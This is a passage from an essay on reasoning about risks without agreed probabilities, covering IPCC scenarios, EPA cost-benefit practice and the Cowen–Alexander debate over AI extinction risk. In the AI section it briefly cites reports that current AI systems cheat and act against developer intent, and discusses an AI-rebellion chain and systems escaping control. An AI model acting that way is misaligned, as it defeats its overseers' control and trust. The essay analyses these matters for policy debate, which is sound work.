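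This is a reasonable answer about what the experts know, but it doesn't address Schneider's prediction about readers. Even when experts are right to withhold a number they cannot support, readers can still make up a worse one. Emissions also differ from floods because governments that read the report can cut emissions, which changes the probability they wanted to know. Any estimate therefore has to include a guess about how its readers will respond.

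Climate scientists published a newer set of scenarios in 2011, also without likelihoods, and the dispute returned. The scenario with the highest emissions, RCP8.5, became the usual choice for studies of what would happen without further climate policy, and many papers called it "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020 that it had been designed as an extreme case. It would require a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and they thought current policies were more likely to lead to about 3°C of warming than to the 5°C that people often associated with RCP8.5. They wanted scenario developers to indicate which futures were more likely.

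Because RCP8.5 had no stated likelihood, many readers treated an extreme possibility as the expected outcome. The usual complaint is that people treat a risk without a number as negligible, which is the opposite error. Researchers kept using RCP8.5 because it had a name, a full set of data and a convenient place at the top of every chart.

Judy Lawrence, Marjolijn Haasnoot and Robert Lempert disagreed with the proposed remedy in a letter to *Nature*. They argued that people who plan ports and coastal defences need to know how their plans would fail, and that they can use an extreme scenario to learn this even if it is unlikely. Lempert has long favoured plans that work across many scenarios. Their argument is stronger for a port authority, which can test a design against several futures, than for a newspaper reader who sees one study that uses RCP8.5 and takes the scenario for a forecast.

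By 2025 scenario designers were in practice making rough judgments of likelihood. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues proposed scenarios for the next round of climate-model experiments, and they set the highest emissions pathway below the old extreme on the grounds that the old one was no longer plausible. Dropping a scenario for that reason is a judgment of probability, even if the remaining scenarios aren't given percentages.

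### The ice missing from the sea-level range

The IPCC's 2007 report projected that average sea level would be 0.18 to 0.59 metres higher in the 2090s than at the end of the 20th century. The range covered six scenarios but, according to a table heading, excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Satellites had recently observed some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica speeding up and discharging more ice into the sea, but the models of the time could not reproduce this well.

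The IPCC partly accounted for the ice sheets by assuming that ice would keep flowing at the faster rates of 1993 to 2003. It also calculated that if this contribution grew in proportion to warming, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres. It stated that scientists understood too little to assess the likelihood of larger rises, or to give a best estimate or an upper limit.

The IPCC's 2007 report left future rapid changes in ice flow out of its projected range for sea-level rise, and many readers ignored its warning about the omission. The 2001 report had given a range of 0.09 to 0.88 metres, with a higher upper end, so some newspapers announced that the IPCC had reduced its forecast. But for each scenario the middle of the new range was within 10% of the 2001 report's average across models, and the two reports treated uncertainty differently. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes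 and Michael Oppenheimer later studied how the 2007 report was written and traced the omission partly to disagreement among its writers about how to estimate the ice's contribution. Leaving that contribution out made the published range look more certain despite the disagreement.

A coastal town that raised its sea wall by 0.59 metres because that was the highest figure in the table would be acting as if the extra ice would add nothing, even if its engineers believed otherwise. They might have read the warning and agreed with it, but had no figure for the extra ice to use when calculating the wall's height. This is strong evidence for the claim about behaviour, although the town is still responsible for choosing an upper limit when the IPCC does not supply one.

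Later reports handled the gap differently. In 2013 the IPCC included an estimate of rapid ice flow, and its likely range for 2100 reached 0.98 metres under the highest emissions pathway. In 2021 it added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, but it kept that figure outside the likely range and gave it no probability. Still, an engineer who knows that 2 metres is possible can at least work out the cost of a wall that high and whether the foundations would allow it to be raised later.

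### Why an unpriced item counts as zero

Many governments require officials to compare the costs and benefits of a new regulation in money. If officials cannot price a benefit, they usually describe it in words and leave it out of the calculation, which gives the same total as valuing it at zero. The same happens to a harm whose probability is missing, because nobody can work out its expected cost.

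Suppose a different town is considering a barrier that costs 10 million and would save an average of 8 million in repairs. It would also save some lives, but the town's accountants refuse to price them, so they calculate a net loss of 2 million. If the council rejects the barrier because of that total, it acts as if the lives were worth less than 2 million, even if every councillor would reject that valuation. But an unpriced benefit counts as zero only if the council decides by the total, and it could instead read the note about lives and build the barrier anyway.

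The accountants could make this easier without pricing a life by reporting that the barrier is worth building if the lives it saves are worth more than 2 million. Analysts call this a break-even calculation. The action threshold serves the same purpose when a probability is unknown.

An American court considered this problem in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had set fuel-economy standards for light trucks by comparing the costs and benefits of making them stricter. It assigned dollar values to several uncertain effects, such as those on traffic congestion, noise and energy security, but not to the reduction in carbon dioxide, because it thought published estimates of that value varied too much. The judges agreed that the estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero" and that leaving it out was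 arbitrary.

The judges objected to how NHTSA had reached its decision, so nobody needed to show that its staff believed carbon emissions were harmless. The agency had used a calculation to choose the standards, so any benefit it left out could not make them stricter. It had also put prices on other effects that were hard to estimate, so it could not easily defend leaving this one out by citing uncertainty alone. The court issued the first version of its opinion in November 2007, and in draft standards the following May NHTSA valued the reduction in carbon emissions at $7 a ton. By 2010 a group of federal agencies had settled on a central figure of $21. The court had accepted that such figures would be open to dispute, and once the agencies stated them, people could challenge them.

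### The EPA stops pricing health benefits

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deliberately left a much larger gap when it set limits on nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines used to generate power. Nitrogen oxides help to form ozone and fine particles, and researchers have linked fine particles to early deaths from heart and lung disease. In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), the agency announced that it would no longer put a money value on the benefits of reducing ozone or fine particles. It would keep counting tons of emissions until it was confident enough in its models to price the effects.

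The agency's reason was that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". It particularly criticised multiplying each ton of pollution by a national average value, which ignores the weather and how many people live nearby. It also considered the health effects harder to estimate where the air already meets national standards. These difficulties are real, and a single figure could hide them.

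The analysis still contains a total. At a discount rate of 3%, EPA estimated that stricter limits on some turbines would cost $19.4 million up to 2032, and that a looser limit on certain large, efficient turbines would save their operators between $53.2 million and $106.4 million, mainly in fuel. The agency therefore concluded that the rule would save a net $33.8 million to $87.0 million. The efficient turbines also emit more nitrogen oxides than the ones they would replace. The agency described this disadvantage in words but included nothing for it in the total.

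The costs are uncertain too. The agency did not know how many companies would build the efficient turbines, so it assumed two to four in every five years and published a range. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, complain that the agency applied its doubts to only one side of the calculation and wrote only six lines about the uncertainty of costs. Hubbell is defending his own work, since he once led the EPA team that built its software for estimating health benefits, but his point about the costs is easy to check and correct.

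Hubbell and Krupnick also dispute that the older figures were falsely precise. The EPA had published confidence limits for decades, and for deaths from fine particles it had given two estimates from different studies and told readers not to average them. In the 2024 draft of the turbine rule, for example, the agency valued the health benefits at between 107 and 505 million dollars, as the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other groups point out in a petition asking it to reconsider. Hardly anyone would mistake that range for a precise figure. If the agency now thinks the range is too narrow, the obvious remedy is to widen it. Leaving the figure blank also withholds the lower end of the range, which may be all a reader needs to make a decision.

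We cannot work out what the change will cost by subtracting the draft's benefits from the final rule's savings, because the draft was far stricter. E&E News' *Greens take EPA to court over new gas plant standards* reports that the draft would have cut emissions by almost 2,700 tons a year by 2032, compared with up to about 300 under the final rule. The draft would also have imposed higher costs, which a full comparison would need to include.

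The agency also has difficulty weighing one pollutant against another without a common unit. It dropped a more effective control technology from most of the rule partly because, it said, the technology releases ammonia, which also helps form fine particles. According to the Environmental Defense Fund and its fellow petitioners, the final rule would result in 178 fewer tons of ammonia than the draft in 2032, but at least 2,363 more tons of nitrogen oxides. A ton of one may do much more harm than a ton of the other, so the tonnages alone don't show which rule is healthier. In the draft, the agency had compared the two pollutants in monetary terms and found that the benefits of cutting nitrogen oxides were greater.

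The EPA denies ignoring anyone's health. "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact," a spokesperson told Axios in *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, wrote that it would still consider lives saved when it set limits (ABC News, 2026). This is a fair reply to the claim that the agency believes pollution is harmless. It may also be a reply to the claim about behaviour, because officials don't have to base their decisions on the total. Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* notes that the law does not require a cost-benefit analysis to set air quality rules.

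Whether the reply succeeds depends on how the agency chose the limits. The petitioners point out that it cited cost savings as a reason for weakening the draft limits. To the extent that it relied on those savings, it compared a sum of money with a paragraph describing the harm, and readers can't tell how much weight it gave that paragraph. The agency could answer by publishing a break-even calculation showing how harmful the extra pollution would have to be to outweigh the savings.

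The potential effect on other rules is much greater. Hubbell and Krupnick quote a 2024 EPA estimate that a tighter national standard for fine particles would bring net health benefits of up to $46 billion in 2032, or as much as $77 for every dollar spent. If the EPA had left the health benefits blank, the remaining dollar figures would have been almost entirely costs.

Six health and environmental groups challenged the turbine rule in the federal appeals court in Washington in March 2026. NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life* sets out their complaint that the agency counted industry's spending on controls but refused to count the savings from cleaner air. The oil and gas industry has also challenged the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). No ruling had appeared by early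 October. The NHTSA decision helps the environmental groups because it rejected uncertainty as a reason to omit a benefit that was clearly above zero. But it came from a different appeals court and concerned a different law, so the Washington court does not have to follow it.

The EPA has also left health effects unpriced in other decisions, including its 2026 repeal of stricter mercury limits for power plants, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2026). In September it ended federal limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. WAMC's *Erasing pollution regulations* (2026) reports that the agency claimed these emissions have "no material impact on global climate change". The EPA has thus taken the lawyer's position on fine particles, that the evidence does not support a figure, but the retired engineer's position on greenhouse gases, that the effect is small. Critics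 can ask for evidence of that small effect without having to infer the agency's belief from a missing figure.

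## Whether ignorance supports a small number: the dispute over AI risk

People now raise the objection most often in arguments about whether AI could kill everyone. In their exchange, neither Tyler Cowen nor Scott Alexander claimed to know how AI would turn out, but they drew very different conclusions from not knowing.

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, Cowen (2023) compared AI with the printing press, fire and fossil fuels, and wrote that nobody who saw their beginnings had any real idea what they would lead to. He recommended "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely, and concluded that people should "take the plunge". He also thinks that people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about AI, because destruction is easier to describe than a future in which everything keeps working. If he is right, high estimates of the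 risk deserve less trust, but it does not follow that the risk is low.

Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander could not find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he considered and rejected three possible versions: that inventions hardly ever kill everyone, that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, and that nobody has proved the danger.

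### Inventions and successor species

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, which are called the reference class. Alexander imagines someone counting a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, none of which killed humanity, and concluding that the risk from a new one is about zero. He answers with a different reference class. By his count, an early human species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and each time the new species wiped out the old, which gives a risk of about 100%. Members of the online forum Less Wrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

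Even the record of inventions is only weak evidence against a risk of 1% or 2%. If each of the hundred had carried a 3% risk of killing everyone, humanity would still have had about a 5% chance of surviving them all. A risk of 1% or 2% is also well above the action threshold in Jones's model of spending on AI risk, which was about a third of 1%. The evidence is weaker still because people could compile the record only in a world where no invention had killed them.

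The successor species are a poor comparison too. None of the earlier species designed its successor or could test it first, and palaeontologists dispute how several of them disappeared. But even a poor comparison can substantially change an estimate. Suppose someone gives the inventions 95% of the weight, with a risk of 1%, and the species only 5%, with a risk of 90%. Her overall estimate is about 5.5%, most of which comes from the comparison she trusts less, and she cannot use data to check whether 5% was the right weight.

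In a comment on Langosco's *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (2023), one reader argued that nearly all technologies developed for economic benefit turn out to be fine, with exceptions such as leaded petrol. The reader left out nuclear bombs because their makers intended them to kill. This exclusion is defensible, but it removes the invention that has come closest to causing a catastrophe.

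### A hundred scenarios

Cowen calls extinction a distant possibility "just like every other future". Alexander takes this to mean that if there are a hundred possible outcomes and extinction is one of them, its probability is 1%. That reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should give them equal probability. It works for a die, because the faces are alike and everyone agrees that there are six.

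There is no agreed list of possible futures. If the possibilities are "extinction" and "no extinction", the principle gives extinction a probability of 50%. If the list has a hundred scenarios and only one is extinction, it gives 1%. If someone then splits that one scenario into 25 ways of dying out, the list has 124 entries and extinction gets about 20%. The probability changes each time, although nobody has learned anything about AI. The IPCC's emissions scenarios had the same problem.

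Keynes, who named the principle of indifference in 1921, showed that it can lead to contradictions. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book might say that it is either red or not red, and give red a probability of 50%. By the same reasoning she would give 50% to black and 50% to blue, for a total of 150%. Keynes concluded that the principle applies only where nobody can split the possibilities further into others of the same kind. Almost any description of the next century can be split in this way, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

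Alexander makes a similar point with an alien starship a hundred miles long. Its crew might want to study humanity, buy uranium or kill everyone, and a clever person could add scenarios until the last of these seemed negligible. But later in the same post he relies on the principle himself. He writes that someone with total uncertainty about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it 50%, and that anyone with another estimate has to present a specific case. This is harmless for nonsense words. For extinction, choosing a list with two entries needs as much defence as choosing one with a hundred. (Alexander's own figure for AI was 33%, which he said he had reached by thinking about the question a lot.)

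Cowen is right that every specific scenario is unlikely, but many scenarios could lead to extinction. Suppose the highest level of the town's river next year is equally likely to be any whole number of centimetres from 1 to 500. Each level has a probability of only 0.2%, but if the bank is 400 centimetres high, the probability of a flood is 20%. People can reasonably worry about a flood without predicting the exact level. Pessimists can also misuse counting. Most possible arrangements of atoms contain no people, but this does not make extinction likely, because the arrangements are not equally likely.

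By 2026 Alexander was using ignorance to argue the other way. He had challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, a longstanding sceptic about AI catastrophe, to a public debate, but they exchanged open letters instead. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) claims that AI has repeatedly improved past the point where Pinker expected it to stall. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but says nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, including just below human ability. A limit exactly there would be one specific scenario among many, so Cowen should also find it unlikely. However, this argument concerns how capable AI will become, and capable AI might not kill anyone.

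### No evidence of danger

The remaining version of Cowen's argument is that people should treat a danger's probability as zero until someone proves the danger is real. Alexander compares this with the early days of COVID-19, when doctors found no study on whether the virus could spread between people and told the public that there was no evidence it could. He agrees that a lack of evidence sometimes justifies doubt. If nobody has shown that a drug cures cancer, it probably doesn't, but that is because most drugs don't.

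In a 2004 article on fallacies about risk, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a related mistake, which he called the ostrich's fallacy. It is the inference that something poses no unacceptable risk because it poses no detectable risk. As a rough rule, studies of disease in human populations can't reliably detect an increase of less than about a tenth. If 10% of people die of heart disease anyway, a chemical that raised this to 11% could escape notice while killing one in every hundred people exposed to it. Few people would accept such a risk if they knew about it.

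How much a lack of evidence shows depends on whether anyone has looked, and whether they would have found the danger if it existed. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a dam has a hidden crack. If she inspects it with a test that detects 80% of cracks and never gives a false alarm, and the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If nobody inspects the dam, there is no evidence of a crack either, but the chance is still 10%.

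Cowen's other remarks are consistent with different estimates of the risk, or with having none. *Tyler Cowen*, a post on Stanford's Book Haven blog, quotes him as having "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world. Someone could say this whether they put the chance at 1% or 30%, or had no view. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023) summarises his position as a demand that the worriers make a more convincing case. It adds that they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is "far from certain". This is mainly a claim about who has to persuade whom, and it does not require extinction to be improbable.

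### No option of standing still

Alexander's list omits the part of Cowen's essay that depends least on assigning AI risk a low probability. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that nobody can stay on the ground, because the period of American dominance and slow technological change that most Americans have known is ending anyway, and people face radical uncertainty with or without AI. He adds that AI could help with other existential risks, that slowing down would favour China, and that he sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation.

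In terms of the action threshold, Cowen argues that restrictions would remove little or none of the risk. If that is true, even a high probability of disaster would not justify them, and he is like the treasurer who thinks the barrier useless. But his agnosticism alone can't support this claim. He also predicts that the good effects of AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which is the kind of long-term forecast he says nobody can make. His doubts about cooperation are easier to defend, because he accepts that people can make imperfect short-term predictions.

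A passenger who has to fly sooner or later still has good reason to get the plane inspected. Cowen partly agrees, since he supports work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. So he does not ignore the risk, although he opposes the protection many of his critics want most.

### Whether safety or failure is the default

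Langosco, who works on AI safety, thinks that arguments about uncertainty often hide a disagreement about what normally happens. Commercial flights normally go well, because engineers have decades of experience and a crash usually requires several failures at once. A new computer program normally fails the first time, and would still fail if its author fixed the first bug. If a company's head of software security thinks its system is almost certainly insecure, telling her that she doesn't fully understand it won't reassure her.

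Langosco concludes that an optimist can't refute a pessimist just by telling him to be less certain. The optimist needs concrete grounds, such as a reason to expect countries to agree on a delay. He does allow some discount for error. He sketches how someone could reach a 90% chance of doom by starting at 99% and lowering it to account for possible good surprises, such as stricter regulation or faster progress in understanding how AI systems work.

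A commenter called titotal replied that disaster requires someone to build highly intelligent AI, the AI to rebel, the rebellion to succeed, and the AI to then kill or enslave everyone. To give the whole chain a 90% probability, a person has to be about 97% sure of each step. Langosco first objected that the steps were not independent, but accepted multiplying the probabilities after titotal explained that each one assumed the earlier steps had happened.

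This is a good argument against 90%, but it doesn't make the risk negligible. Someone with no idea about any of the four steps might give each one 50%, which makes about 6% overall. Splitting the same story into eight steps would give 0.4%. A pessimist could list four things that all have to go right for humanity to survive, give each one 50%, and get a 94% chance of disaster. Without evidence about the steps, multiplying them has the same weakness as counting scenarios.

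Some of that evidence comes from current systems, which, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, often do things their developers did not intend and cheat "not infrequently". This suggests that failure is common, at least for now. But aviation also became safe because engineers survived failures and learned from them, so the evidence would be more worrying if a single failure could end that learning.

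### Why forecasts may be too weak for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case than Cowen. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2024), they largely agree with Alexander that people can put probabilities on unique events, but they object to governments relying on the probabilities people have given for existential risk from AI.

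Narayanan and Kapoor start with reference classes. An insurer estimating a driver's risk of an accident can choose between several sets of similar drivers, and the choice might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is informative about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

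A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

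That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Among "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, the median was 0.38%.

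### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether she overestimates rare disasters, so a good record may not be enough reason to trust her forecasts of them without an explanation. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another forecaster, G, also knows it but never reports less than 1%. F is the better forecaster, but their forecasts differ only for the one event in a hundred whose true probability is below 1%.

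Suppose the judges use the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F's average advantage is then on the order of 0.01 squared, or 1 in 10,000, while luck moves a single score by about 0.3. Averaging over *N* forecasts divides the effect of luck by the square root of *N*. They conclude that *N* has to be on the order of 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, before F has a 95% chance of coming out ahead. The Brier score, which uses squared errors, would require about a trillion forecasts.

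These figures are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so chance affects each of them separately. If they answered the same questions, most of the effect of chance would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. About 1,000 would be enough if every event had a true probability below 1%, because roughly five of the events would happen, whereas G's forecasts would imply at least ten. A habit of overestimating rare events is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble human extinction, so their point about reference classes still stands.

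They also suspect that the published numbers are too high, because people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also raise the numbers. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side. This last effect is not always a bias, since someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is also the right figure for calculating expected losses.

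Defenders of such forecasts reply that the alternative is vaguer. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. They also say that an official's 15% estimate was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism about technology, which implies a limit near 0.015%. It is hard to discuss the risk without some figure in mind.

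Numbers also make changes of opinion easier to see. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the combined probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022. Russia invaded on 24 February. Unlike extinction from AI, that question had a deadline and fresh evidence every day, but forecasters can also track the probability of possible warning signs, such as a major cyberattack by an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a probability of extinction adds anything to those forecasts.

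### Estimates since 2022

In a 2026 repost, *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. The estimates haven't converged. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports a forecast by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and some older forecasts. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a survey of AI researchers, and Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, gives the range of Alexander's estimates.

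| Date | Forecaster | Event | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | superforecasters (median) | extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| 2023 | nine expert forecasters | AI catastrophe that kills most people by 2200 | 30.5% | The Irish Times |
| December 2024 | AI researchers (median) | extinction or extreme disempowerment | 10% | Hanania |
| September 2026 | a researcher at Anthropic | AI kills everyone by 2030 | over 10% | The Irish Times |
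| by November 2026 | Alexander | extinction from AI, no date | 20% to 33% | Pinker |

These forecasts concern different events and periods, so they don't form a trend. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, told The Irish Times that predictions vary widely because "we are clueless". But she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, and telling which group is closer requires some knowledge. Disagreement alone doesn't support 0.38% any more than 30.5%.

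The mathematician Timothy Gowers draws the opposite practical conclusion from the same ignorance. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. With so much at stake, he wants more people to think about the question. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That calculation also assumes that the probability is at least 0.1%, since a smaller one couldn't be lowered by that much.

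Even an accurate forecast may be the wrong number for deciding what to do. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that optimistic forecasters may be assuming that governments will regulate AI. Suppose the risk is 10% without regulation and 1% with it, and a forecaster is 90% sure that regulation is coming. She will report a risk of 1.9%. A government that took this as a reason not to regulate would face a risk of 10%. The probability to compare with the action threshold is the one without protection. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that anyone can define that probability for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

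Cowen has asked the pessimists to back their opinions with money. According to Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, he argues that if catastrophe is likely, signs of it should move markets before it arrives, so worriers ought to be able to profit. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answers that people worried about safety have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. One would expect this from people who think AI will become extremely powerful before it becomes lethal, so their portfolios may look like those of optimists. Insurance prices are also a poor guide to the risk, because neither buyers nor sellers know how to price it, and several large insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude it.

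### Whether legitimacy is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is tiny, but they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader of the 2024 essay replied that if nobody can estimate the danger from AI, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader added that policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

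This criticism of what the essay says about restrictions is fair, though the two kinds of ignorance are not equal. Governments have restricted many technologies, so people have some experience of how such rules backfire. Calling restrictions "unnecessary" is harder to defend without a number, because the word implies that the risk is small or that other measures would deal with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could drop both predictions and still argue that the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. A burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A court can acquit someone for lack of proof without finding that he is probably innocent, and a regulator can refuse to license a drug for lack of trials without finding that it is probably dangerous. So someone can put the burden on one side without judging the risk improbable, but they need a reason for choosing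 that side.

Their reason is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, an idea philosophers call public justification. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that citizens owe one another reasons they could all reasonably accept, and that these may include uncontroversial scientific findings. Suppose a government banned open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, because a panel of forecasters put the risk of extinction at 3%. People who lost out because of the ban could ask how the panel got its figure, and they might reasonably reject the answer.

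Someone who accepts this argument can think extinction is 10% likely and still oppose the ban, just as a juror can suspect a defendant is guilty and still vote to acquit. The claim about belief is then false in her case, and she can answer the demand for justification without relying on a low probability.

However, a government does not have to rely on the panel's figure. People who disagree about the probability might accept that qualified experts are worried, that nobody can show the risk is below 1%, and that extinction is irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, although nobody can measure that risk either. The government would therefore need something that sets AI apart, such as evidence of systems escaping their developers' control. Citizens could examine that evidence without agreeing on a probability.

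The people exposed to the risk are also owed a justification for it. Véliz complains that those who bear most of the risk don't make the decisions, and compares AI executives to the bankers of 2008. The public could reasonably reject a policy that lets companies expose everyone to a danger nobody can measure. States already require the developers of drugs and aircraft to show that their products are safe, but they don't require publishers to prove that a book is harmless. Deciding whether to regulate AI like drugs or like books is another choice of reference class.

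An argument from legitimacy also applies only to coercion, so it gives no reason to refuse money for safety research. And following it can do great harm when the risk is catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. If so, a state that waited for reasons nobody could reasonably reject might not be free to restrict AI until restrictions could no longer help.

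## What waiting for better evidence assumes

People who call an estimate premature usually want to know more before they estimate the risk. Critics who object that these people have estimated it anyway are treating waiting as the same choice as ignoring the risk for good. The two choices look alike for a while, because neither a council waiting for a river survey nor one that has forgotten the river has a flood barrier. But waiting can be the best choice at probabilities where ignoring the risk would be a mistake.

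### The value of keeping a choice open

The standard argument for waiting comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and from the French economist Claude Henry, who published a similar result the same year. Suppose a government can build on a wilderness now or leave it alone, and does not know how much people will value it later. If it leaves the land alone, it can still build after learning that few people care, but if it builds, it can't get the wilderness back after learning that people care a great deal. Leaving the land alone has extra value because the government can use what it learns only if it hasn't already built.

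Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain, cannot undo the choice and has a chance to learn more. It does not depend on the decision-maker disliking risk.

The argument favours whichever option leaves more choices open. In the wilderness case that means not building, because construction is the irreversible step. The town has a reason to delay the barrier, since it can't recover the money once the barrier is built, but it also has a reason to build, since it can't bring back an old quarter destroyed by a flood. Governments face the same conflict over emissions. They will have scrapped power stations unnecessarily if they cut quickly and the climate turns out to be less sensitive than they feared, but they may have to scrap even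 more later if they cut slowly and it turns out to be more sensitive.

### When a chance to learn justifies more precaution

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich asked when economic theory supports the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. In their model, people consume a product in two periods. It may turn out to be toxic, and any damage in the second period grows with the amount that has built up. The paper compares two societies with the same initial beliefs, only one of which expects its scientists to learn more before the second period.

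Expecting news affects how much a society consumes today in two ways. The society can adapt to the news later, so it will be better off on average and has less reason to cut consumption now. But its future is more variable, because it will react strongly to what it learns, and people who save against an uncertain future will consume less now. Gollier and colleagues show that the second effect is larger only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk.

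If *v*(*c*) is the value of consuming an amount *c*, risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. In the most widely used family of functions for *v*, risk aversion equals *γ*/*c* and prudence equals (*γ* + 1)/*c*, where *γ* is a fixed number. The condition is then *γ* + 1 > 2*γ*, or *γ* < 1. If *γ* is exactly 1, the prospect of learning more makes no difference. If it is above 1, people should take less precaution now because they expect to learn more. Published estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100, so economists can't say with confidence which case applies. For many other functions, the answer also depends on the particular risk.

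Irreversible damage strengthens the case for precaution. In a simulation with *γ* = 0.5, the best level of consumption today fell from 10 to 4 as the expected news became more informative. When nobody could remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed, it fell to less than 2. With *γ* = 2, better information and irreversibility had opposite effects, so the best level of consumption could rise or fall. Charles Kolstad, another economist, had pointed out that investment in pollution control can also be irreversible. Someone who invests and then learns that the damage is low can't recover the investment at once, and in his model this made early precaution a mistake.

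Expecting to know more later is therefore not, by itself, a reason to delay or to hurry. The model also starts from a probability for each level of toxicity, so someone who says no probability is available can't use the model to show that waiting is the better policy.

### One year of delay on the river

A small change to the flood example shows how much a person who waits has to assume. Suppose the building work upstream may have created a serious hazard, and let *q* be the probability that it has. If the hazard is real, the chance of a flood is 20% overall and 5% in the coming year. Otherwise, there will be no flood. A free study will establish whether the hazard is real by the end of that year. As before, a flood costs 1,000 million, and the barrier costs 10 million and halves the chance of any flood after it is built.

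The expected costs, in millions, are:

- building now: 10 + 100*q*
- never building: 200*q*
- waiting for the study: 134.5*q*

The last figure is calculated as follows. If the hazard is not real, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, the town is unprotected for a year, with an expected loss of 50. If the flood has not come by then, the town builds the barrier, which adds 9.5 to the expected cost. The barrier halves the remaining 15 percentage points of risk, leaving an expected loss of 75.

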